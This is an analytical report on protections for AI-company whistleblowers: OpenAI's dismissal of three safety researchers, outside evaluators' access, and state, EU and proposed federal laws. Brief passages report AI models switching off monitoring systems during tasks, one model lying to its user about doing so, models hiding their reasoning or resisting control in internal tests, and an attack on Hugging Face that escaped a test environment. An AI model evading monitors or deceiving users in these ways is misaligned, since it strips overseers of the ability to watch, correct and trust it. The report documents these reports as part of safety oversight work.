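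The letter asks OpenAI to keep its promise to bring in outside evaluators, preserve its ability to monitor models, and let staff talk openly with outside safety researchers. OpenAI said it agreed. As thezvi points out, the company would have said so whether or not it meant it, so its agreement is weak evidence about why it dismissed the people who wrote the letter.

The researchers can report what OpenAI told them, but they can only infer why its executives fired them. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) cites a post in which Korbak said he believes he was fired for warning that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that Balesni wrote on X that OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. He later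 seemed less certain. In a post quoted by The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*, he said that part of him wished it had only been a bad investigation mixed with "paranoia and lack of sleep".

According to thezvi, most outsiders who discussed the dismissals believed the researchers, partly because of OpenAI's record. In 2024 the company dismissed two other researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. Aschenbrenner says he was really dismissed for taking security concerns to the board. That history is a good reason to be suspicious, but it can't replace evidence about the later dismissals, especially since the 2024 case was also disputed. Current OpenAI employees said nothing publicly, perhaps because they thought the dismissals were fair, or because they were afraid of being next.

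The researchers say they were not the source of the leak to The Information, and that it hurt their attempt to get companies to agree on limits. If they are telling the truth, an anonymous source was safe while three people who had openly criticised the company lost their jobs in the search for that source. A tester who posts anonymously about the cancelled cyberattack test could put a colleague in the same position, probably one who had already complained about the cancellation.

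### Lawmakers ask for the evidence

On 29 October, twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives wrote to Altman about the "apparent whistleblowers" he had dismissed. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the lawmakers asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. They wanted answers by 13 November. The lawmakers were relying on press reports and the two sides' own statements, so their letter does not independently confirm either account. No court or regulator appears to have published a finding on the dismissals.

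The lawmakers also raised a case very similar to the tester's. Citing the New York Times, they said two OpenAI employees had told executives, months before the Hugging Face attack, that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives reportedly replied that testing had to move fast so the models could ship on time. OpenAI's 31 August reply to an earlier letter from the group's leader, Greg Casar, did not mention these warnings.

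Nobody disputes that the attack happened, which makes the reported warnings look prescient. OpenAI said in October that when it replayed the attack, its new monitors flagged it more than 30 hours ahead. This suggests better monitoring could have helped, although it is easier to build a monitor that catches an attack after studying it. The account of what the two employees said and how executives replied still depends on the newspaper's sources. If the warnings were in writing, OpenAI could clear this up by giving Congress the messages.

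### Confiding in an evaluator

The dismissed researchers feared that OpenAI would use their case as an excuse to drop METR or restrict outside evaluators. It didn't drop METR, and on 16 November it announced agreements for METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire to work inside the company during a pilot programme.

OpenAI and Apollo disagree about the evaluators' access, which Altman had promised in September would be similar to an employee's. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) reports that in early December Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said publicly that OpenAI wasn't providing the access it had promised. He said OpenAI had interpreted the whole scope of the evaluation as part of one model's training. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, replied that Meinke had misrepresented an initial offer and that Apollo could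 ask for more. Neither man identified a particular request that OpenAI had refused, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI is withholding evidence or the two sides are still negotiating.

Apollo wants to know, among other things, whether a model has tried to work against OpenAI's intentions during internal use. Employees who use the models every day might be its best source, but Wang worries that they "will be too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on". Apollo's terms may not reassure them. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes Apollo's explanation that it can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Infobae reports that Apollo can discuss confidential matters only with authorised employees, must keep a record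 of formal conversations, and works on OpenAI's computers.

If the tester worked at a company with similar rules and told an evaluator about the cancelled test, the company might later learn her name from the record of that conversation. It would also know that somebody had talked if the evaluator asked it to confirm what she had said. Like a regulator's random checks, routine requests from the evaluator for the logs of every required test would make her safer.

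Apollo can explain in its final report how any redactions affect its conclusions. Nightingale, an AI safety non-profit, predicts that Apollo will probably have to report that it couldn't reach a conclusion. That result would not be a sign that the models are safe or that OpenAI has something to hide, unless Apollo says what it asked for and didn't get.

### More than two dozen unnamed sources

Mills published her Axios article a week after OpenAI announced the pilot. The headline attributes the fears about unreleased models to employees, but she describes her sources as people "familiar with the internal debates", and some of the people she cites are outside the two companies. Readers can't tell how many of the two dozen work at Anthropic or OpenAI, how many saw the worrying test results themselves, or how many heard about them from the same colleague.

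Parts of the article don't depend on its anonymous sources. The sources say Anthropic and OpenAI have models far more powerful than any they have released, and both companies have shown this publicly. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped produce hundreds of mathematical results. Readers can accept that these models exist without knowing whether every proof is correct.

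Named sources also support the claim that models are becoming harder to monitor. Korbak and colleagues quote Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, as calling the ability to monitor chains of thought "fragile and unfortunately trending in a negative direction". OpenAI has disclosed two cases in which its models switched off monitoring systems during tasks. According to The Hans India, Astra lied to the user about it in one of those cases.

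The most alarming claims rest on the unnamed sources alone. The sources described models that hid their reasoning and models that had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. The Hugging Face attack makes this believable, but it doesn't show how often such failures happen or whether the newest models are worse. Several employees also fear that executives will choose profits over safety. That is partly a prediction, so even a full set of test results couldn't confirm it.

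Some of the sources think researchers can solve the problem, while others want companies to stop training new models. This disagreement is mild evidence that they weren't all repeating an agreed story. A plot by one company against the other also seems unlikely, because the article criticises both. Other AI developers might benefit from the article, but there is no sign that any of them was a source.

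In their published replies, neither company questioned the sources' motives. Anthropic's spokesperson even said that "the hardest safety work is still ahead". Twitter and Facebook, by contrast, had attacked the former employees who criticised them. But it is harder to discredit an anonymous critic, and after the three dismissals OpenAI had good reason to avoid appearing to hunt for critics again.

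After the article appeared, Casar said Americans "deserve to hear directly from these employees", according to IBTimes UK. In a public hearing, they would have to give up the anonymity that let them speak. A congressional committee could instead interview them privately, confirm where they work, and ask each of them which tests they had seen firsthand. It could then ask the companies for the results of those tests without naming its sources.

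## Laws and company policies for AI staff

No federal law written for AI staff would stop Anthropic or OpenAI from dismissing employees for speaking privately to a congressional committee. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, explain that federal law generally protects private-sector workers only when they report particular kinds of wrongdoing, and that most warnings about AI safety don't qualify. AI staff therefore depend mainly on state and European laws. Congress is considering two proposals that would change this, shown in the last two columns of the table.

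| | California's SB 53 | EU directive and AI Act | New York labour law | AI Whistleblower Protection Act (pending) | Section 113 (draft) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who is covered | Employees who assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents | Anyone who learned of the breach through work, including contractors' staff | Current and former employees, and some contractors | Current and former employees and contractors | Current and former employees and contractors |
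| Which dangers count | Breaches of the Act; catastrophic risks | Breaches of the AI Act | Breaches of law; substantial and specific dangers | Breaches of federal law; failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger; security lapses | Breaches of federal law; perhaps substantial and specific dangers |
| Protected recipients | Attorney General, federal authorities, responsible managers | Company channels, national authorities, the AI Office; the public in some cases | Supervisors and public bodies | Regulators, police, Congress, responsible managers | Regulators, police, Congress, responsible managers |
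| Anonymity | Large developers must accept anonymous internal reports | The AI Office accepts anonymous reports; each country decides for other channels | No guarantee | No guarantee | No guarantee |
| Feedback | Monthly, on internal reports | Normally within three months from national authorities | None required | None required | None required |
| Remedy | Court orders and legal fees | Set by national law | Reinstatement, back pay and damages | Reinstatement, double back pay and damages | Reinstatement, double back pay and damages |

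Only the Californian and European rules cover anonymous reports or feedback. The others deal with what happens after an employer has punished an employee, and by then the employer usually knows who she is. Under the US Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), an employee who claims retaliation has to complain to the Secretary of Labor, who must notify the employer and anyone else she names. An employee who reported anonymously therefore has to identify herself to get her job back.

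### California's anonymous channel

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. Its whistleblower section covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of serious safety incidents. That includes a safety tester, but probably not a salesperson who hears that a safety test was cancelled. Transformer notes that SB 1047, the bill Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, had a broader definition of "employee". California's general whistleblower law still covers the salesperson, but it protects only reports of lawbreaking, not reports of dangers that break no law.

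Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also let these employees report anonymously inside the company. The company must update the reporter every month on its investigation, which in practice requires something like the mailboxes that hotline vendors offer. Every quarter, it must share the reports with its officers and directors, except anyone accused in a report.

The statute doesn't say who should run the channel, so a company could give the job to its own lawyers. It also doesn't provide an appeal if the company closes a case without acting. Because the law guarantees the channel only to staff who work on safety risks, the company may know from the start that an unsigned report came from someone in a small group. A company could easily reduce this problem by opening the channel to everyone.

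An employee who alleges retaliation has to show that her report contributed to the company's decision to act against her. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have made the same decision anyway. She can ask a court for a temporary order while the case continues, which could matter more to her than damages several years later.

### Europe's reporting tool

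The EU AI Office, which supervises developers of general-purpose models, opened an online reporting tool in November 2025. It accepts anonymous reports in any official EU language, and reporters can log back in to read updates and answer questions. But the EU's whistleblower directive, which protects people from retaliation at work, didn't extend to breaches of the AI Act until 2 August 2026. Before then, someone who reported such a breach had legal protection only if it also broke another law that the directive covered.

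The directive protects people who report breaches of the law, but not people who report dangers that break no law. This limit matters less than it might, because the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to test them and to assess and reduce serious risks. Cancelling a cyberattack test could therefore be a breach. In the same situation, an American employee might struggle to name any federal law that her manager had broken.

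National authorities must normally acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months, or six in difficult cases. A tester who reports a problem a month before a release may not find out in time whether anyone will act.

A whistleblower's protection also depends on where she works. An employee in Dublin or Paris can take her employer to a national court. A tester in San Francisco can send the AI Office the same report, but if she were fired, a European court would have trouble getting her job back.

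### When no law has been broken

New York and Illinois have their own frontier AI laws, and employees there can also use general employment laws that, unlike California's, cover reports of dangerous practices even when those practices are legal. New York's law protects someone who tells a supervisor or a public body about a practice that she reasonably believes poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. She normally has to try to warn her employer before going to a public body. Sayidali and colleagues describe New York as the exception among the states, but Illinois added a similar clause to its Whistleblower Act in 2025.

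The phrase "substantial and specific danger" comes from the law that protects federal employees. Teresa Chambers, chief of the US Park Police, lost her job after telling the *Washington Post* in 2003 that staff shortages were putting the public at risk. A federal appeals court ruled that judges should consider how likely the harm is, how soon it might happen and how serious it would be. She won her job back in 2011.

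An AI employee who says that powerful models might be dangerous one day would probably fail that test. One who says that a particular model wrote working attacks on hospital software, and that the company will release it on Friday, has a much better chance of passing. But the details that strengthen her legal protection also make her easier to identify.

Sayidali and colleagues use the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face to show why whistleblower protection should cover reports of dangers that break no law. Suppose an employee had noticed beforehand that OpenAI's test environment might not contain the model, and had told a government body. A weak test environment isn't obviously illegal, so it is unclear whether current law would have protected her. If protection applies only after someone has broken a law, she may not be able to report the risk safely until the attack has happened.

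SB 53 covers some lawful dangers, but only catastrophic ones. Suppose a tester thinks a model will help criminals shut down a group of hospitals, killing 20 people and causing $200 million in damage. That harm is well below California's threshold of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. The federal phrase has no fixed number, so a court could decide that 20 deaths are enough. The tester also wouldn't have to estimate the death toll before deciding whether she could safely speak.

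The objection to such a flexible standard is that employers can't know in advance which complaints they must tolerate, and employees can't know whether a judge will agree with them about the danger. Decades of rulings on federal employees would help, but probably few of them involved anything like an untested AI model.

### The bill that Grassley tried to fast-track

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with sponsors from both parties. According to *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, published by Grassley's office, 22 groups have urged the chairman of the Senate committee handling the bill to support it. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes.

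In late September Grassley tried to pass his bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any single senator can block. The attempt failed, and the bill was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). The failure is weak evidence of how many senators would vote for the bill.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would require an employee to reasonably believe that what she reports is a violation or a security lapse, but not to prove that her employer broke the law. This is slightly stricter than good faith, which is how Luskin summarises the requirement in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, because a sincere belief without reasonable grounds wouldn't be enough.

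The bill's clause on lawful dangers protects reports that somebody has failed "to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger, but not reports of the danger alone. In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, an analysis by the non-profits AIWI and CARMA, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) urge Congress to delete the quoted words. They argue that a whistleblower would have to establish both the danger and the poor response, that no court has defined an appropriate response, and that a company could cite almost any gesture as proof that it had responded.

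The first of these worries seems a little overstated, because the tester would need only a reasonable belief that the response was inadequate. But the wording makes timing a problem, because if she tells a regulator the day after she finds a serious danger, the company has hardly had time to give an inadequate response. To be sure of protection, she might have to tell her managers first and wait, which gives them a chance to work out who is likely to go to the regulator.

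Gitau and colleagues also object that the bill covers breaches of federal law but not of state law. A researcher who told a regulator that her employer had broken SB 53 might have a claim in California but not under the federal act. Sayidali and Koch, who worked on both analyses, support the bill and want it stronger, so their list of gaps is more useful for understanding the text than for predicting how courts would apply it. Their August article also wrongly credits the defence-bill version with adding contractors, whom Grassley's original bill already covers.

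### Section 113 and the fate of state law

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan put forward the other proposal, a discussion draft, in June 2026. Section 113 of the US House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) copies most of Grassley's bill but changes what an employee can report. It replaces his clauses on dangers and security lapses with protection for reports of breaches of federal law, plus any other disclosure "under" two paragraphs of the law for federal employees.

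One of those paragraphs covers violations of any law and substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety. If a court decides that the draft incorporates this whole list, section 113 would protect more disclosures than Grassley's bill. The tester could report a danger without saying anything about the company's response, and she could probably report a breach of SB 53 too. But a court might decide that only a government employee can make a disclosure "under" a law for government employees. The reference would then add no protection for staff at AI companies, and they would not be covered if they reported a danger that broke no law. Congress could avoid years of argument by writing out the list in the draft.

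The same draft would bar states for three years from enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) says this could override three state laws on frontier developers. The draft exempts laws of general application, so New York's labour law should remain enforceable. SB 53's whistleblower section is more at risk because it applies only to frontier developers. If it were overridden, a Californian tester would lose a guaranteed anonymous channel with monthly updates but gain a right to sue if her employer punished her.

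Congress has since split up the package. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the House Science Committee approved eleven bills in July. The safety rules for frontier models went into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, announced on 23 July (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). In September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a combined bill that the House could vote on in December. Section 113 will matter only if a bill that reaches the floor includes its text.

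The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) could also help whistleblowers, because it would let a cabinet secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order could last up to 45 days, and in an emergency the secretary could issue it without warning the company. The secretary could therefore act on a tester's report before a model is released, which neither NASA nor the SEC could do.

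However, the company could then ask for a hearing, where the secretary would have to hand over all the information behind the order. If that included the tester's report, her employer might recognise her from its contents. The secretary could protect her by using the report only as a reason to demand the company's test results, and then basing the order on those.

### What a dismissed employee would get back

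Both federal proposals promise reinstatement and double back pay, but these remedies are less generous than they sound because equity is clearly a large part of pay at AI companies. Gitau and colleagues cite median pay of about $557,000 a year for an Anthropic engineer, with 44 to 57 per cent of it in equity. These figures come from people who reported their own pay to a website, and they may not be typical.

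Suppose an engineer's salary is half of that sum, $278,500. Her employer fires her for reporting a danger, and she is out of work for a year and loses $2 million in unvested shares. If a court counts only salary, double back pay comes to $557,000, about a quarter of her loss. Gitau and colleagues similarly estimate that existing remedies cover 20 to 30 per cent of the harm. Courts have sometimes awarded damages for lost shares, but they often treat the value of shares in a private company as speculative. Naming equity in the bill would settle the question.

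The amounts are also small for the employer. Gitau and colleagues propose fining companies up to 1 per cent of worldwide revenue for each violation, or up to $50 million for a company with $5 billion in revenue. They also propose criminal penalties for managers who knowingly retaliate. A fine that large would deter retaliation much better than back pay, but it might also lead a company to fight every claim to the end, and long cases are harder on the employee than on the company.

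Many AI researchers work in the United States on visas that depend on their employer, so a dismissed employee may also have to leave the country long before the Labor Department reaches a decision. Neither federal proposal mentions this. Gitau and colleagues suggest letting such an employee stay and work for up to two years once she has made a credible case, with renewals while her complaint is pending.

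### Trade secrets, security and false claims

Companies' main objection is that staff could give away trade secrets and call it whistleblowing. Transformer says executives are right to fear this. The laws partly answer the objection by limiting who may receive a report, because a regulator that learns how a model works is much less of a commercial threat than a competitor or a newspaper. Federal trade secret law also lets people disclose secrets in confidence to officials or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of law. That exception doesn't mention dangers that break no law, so an employee who reports one could win her job back and still be sued over the documents she disclosed.

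Grassley's bill protects only "lawful" acts of reporting, and a company could argue that copying thousands of files wasn't one. The tester would be safer telling the regulator where to find the test logs than taking them.

The security objection is harder to answer, because a detailed report that a company guards its models badly would be useful to a thief. Grassley's bill would protect employees who send such reports to any member of Congress, but it doesn't specify how an office should receive or store them. This is a reason for Congress to set up a secure channel, staffed by people who can understand the reports. Employees should still be protected, because a thief may find the weakness even if nobody reports it.

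The third objection is that protection attracts false claims, and the experiments in Hamburg partly support it. Players who were about to lose their jobs often accused innocent managers when an accusation automatically protected them. Requiring whistleblowers to have a reasonable belief in their claims should discourage the most obvious fabrications. But Gitau and colleagues also want courts to presume retaliation whenever an employer punishes someone within 90 days of a report, as California already does, so an employee who expects a bad review could file a weak report first to gain that protection.

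The employer could still rebut the presumption, for instance with poor reviews it wrote before the report. Without the presumption, an employee can find it very hard to prove why she lost her job. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said her concerns had nothing to do with the dismissal and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but OpenAI has the records of its decision, so it makes sense to ask the company to explain it.

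### The tester

SB 53 covers the tester who knows about the cancelled cyberattack test, because her job is to assess dangerous capabilities. If her company promised the test in its published safety framework, cancelling it probably broke the Act, and she wouldn't need to show that the model could kill anybody. She can use the company's anonymous channel, write to the Attorney General, or do both.

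If the framework didn't promise the test, she has to argue that the model poses a catastrophic risk, which is hard without the test that would have shown it. Under Grassley's bill she could argue instead that releasing an untested model was a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger. Her argument would be stronger if earlier versions had come close to failing the test.

The tester's manager might also ask her to record the test as complete. Neither federal proposal clearly protects an employee who refuses, and Gitau and colleagues want to add that protection. They also want to protect a colleague who helps the tester prepare her report. At present, that colleague is safer making a separate report.

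### The outside evaluator

Suppose a researcher at a non-profit tests a model for its developer and discovers that the developer published only the flattering results. SB 53 protects a developer's own employees, so it doesn't cover her. Grassley's bill covers employees and contractors, but it defines an employer as whoever pays them, and the developer doesn't pay her. Gitau and colleagues conclude that she has no protection against the developer.

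She would have some protection against the non-profit. If it dismissed her because the developer complained, it would be punishing an employee for reporting an AI violation, which the bill forbids. But the developer can instead end the non-profit's access to its models, leaving her and all her colleagues with nothing to test. The non-profit knows this, so it may discourage her from reporting. Unpaid researchers who test models through ordinary accounts are in an even weaker position, because the company can close their accounts.

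Gitau and colleagues propose extending the bill to anyone with access to a non-public model under a written agreement, and barring developers from using such agreements to retaliate. Congress similarly extended a whistleblower law on shareholder fraud to employees of subsidiaries after officials had dismissed many of their claims, and the Supreme Court later ruled that it also covered contractors' employees.

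The European directive already provides most of the protection that outside evaluators need. It covers people who work for contractors and subcontractors, counts the early cancellation of a contract as retaliation, and extends protection to organisations connected with the person reporting. If evaluators are to work inside AI companies, as several now do at OpenAI, American lawmakers need to close an obvious gap in whistleblower protection.

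### The employee who talks to a safety group or the press

The American laws and bills give almost no protection to an employee who goes to a journalist or an independent safety group. SB 53, New York's law and both federal proposals list the people she may tell, and neither journalists nor charities are among them. The three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 had all talked to outside safety specialists. Even if Congress had already passed Grassley's bill, it would not have protected those conversations in themselves, though it could have protected a warning to a manager or a regulator about the same problem.

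Gitau and colleagues want to protect public disclosure in three situations: when an employee has already reported and nobody acted within a reasonable time, when she reasonably believes the danger is serious and imminent, or when she reasonably believes reporting would be futile or lead to retaliation or a cover-up. The rule would not cover classified information. They say that letting employees go straight to the public would be unprecedented in the United States. Most private-sector laws don't protect employees who do this, but the federal employees' law protected Chambers when she went to a newspaper.

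The European directive, which EU countries had to put into national law by December 2021, protects public disclosure under similar conditions. But it may not do much for staff who tell a safety group something in confidence, because that is neither a report to an authority nor a public disclosure.

One argument against protecting such conversations is that the company can't control what happens to the information afterwards. A safety group might have poor security or take money from a competitor. The conversations may still deserve protection because many employees aren't sure whether what they have seen is dangerous, and asking a regulator is intimidating. AIWI offers a service called Third Opinion, which lets insiders anonymously ask independent experts a question without revealing confidential information. An employee could ask how serious it is to skip a certain kind of test without saying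 where she works. That should be safe in most cases, but the experts can only answer in general terms if the question leaves out the details.

### What companies promise their staff

A company can offer employees more protection than the law requires or frighten them out of using rights they already have. In July 2024 insiders complained that OpenAI's confidentiality agreements seemed to require staff to get permission before speaking to regulators. OpenAI said it had never tried to prevent such reports, and published its whistleblowing policy a few months later.

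Courts may refuse to enforce an agreement like that, but employees don't know this and keep quiet anyway, according to a Government Accountability Office report cited by Sayidali and colleagues. The SEC therefore punishes companies for imposing agreements that impede reports to it, even if the agreements silenced nobody. Neither federal AI proposal contains a similar rule. Under both, a contract can't remove an employee's rights, but this helps only employees who know it before they decide whether to speak.

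OpenAI's policy should be judged mainly on who receives the reports. The company announced an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors in March 2024, but reports go through the lawyers who would have to defend the company. It would be better to send serious safety reports to the lawyers and an independent director at the same time, so that no single department could suppress them.

In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous models, Anthropic promised that staff could anonymously report breaches of the rules to the officer in charge of them, and that reports about the officer would go to the board. This route to the board doesn't provide an appeal for someone whose report the officer has read and rejected.

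In December 2025 Transformer reported that Anthropic was about to publish a full whistleblowing policy, which would make it the second major AI company to do so. Karl Koch, who runs AIWI, distinguishes publishing a policy from "Level 2 transparency", his term for publishing how often staff use the channel and what comes of their reports. This information matters because the text of a policy doesn't show whether staff use it or whether it works. OpenAI hadn't committed to Level 2 transparency, and it wasn't clear whether Anthropic would.

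Other companies have offered less. Alphabet and Meta didn't answer Transformer's questions about whether they would publish their policies. Meta has enforced an arbitration clause that bars a former policy director, Sarah Wynn-Williams, from promoting her book about the company. Koch says another company, which he wouldn't name, sent AIWI a legal demand to stop its campaign for companies to publish their whistleblowing policies. His account is the only evidence for this, and he has an interest in showing that his campaign is needed. SB 53 now requires every large developer it covers to have an anonymous channel, so covered companies that refuse to describe theirs can't be keeping its existence secret.

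### Grades and surveys

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, grades companies on their safety practices in its *AI Safety Index*. The summer 2025 edition covered seven developers and 33 indicators, and a panel of outside experts assigned the grades. It found that only OpenAI had published its full whistleblowing policy. The index rewards disclosure, and outsiders can't assess unpublished policies, so OpenAI could score higher than its rivals on this point even if its policy was worse.

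Grades based on documents also can't show whether employees trust the channel. A researcher would have to ask them, and voluntary surveys are easy to misread. Suppose 100 of a company's 3,000 employees answer, and 60 say they wouldn't trust its hotline. The true share could be close to 60 per cent, or as low as 2 per cent if everyone who distrusts the hotline answered and almost everyone else ignored the survey.

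Inviting a random sample and following up with people who don't reply would narrow that range. The company could do this easily because it has a list of its staff, but employees who distrust its hotline may distrust its survey too. An outside group would seem safer to them but usually has no such list. The company should probably supply the list and let an outside group choose the sample, collect the answers and publish only totals. The survey should ask whether employees know who reads a report, whether they believe the channel is anonymous, and whether they have ever seen a danger and decided not to report it there.
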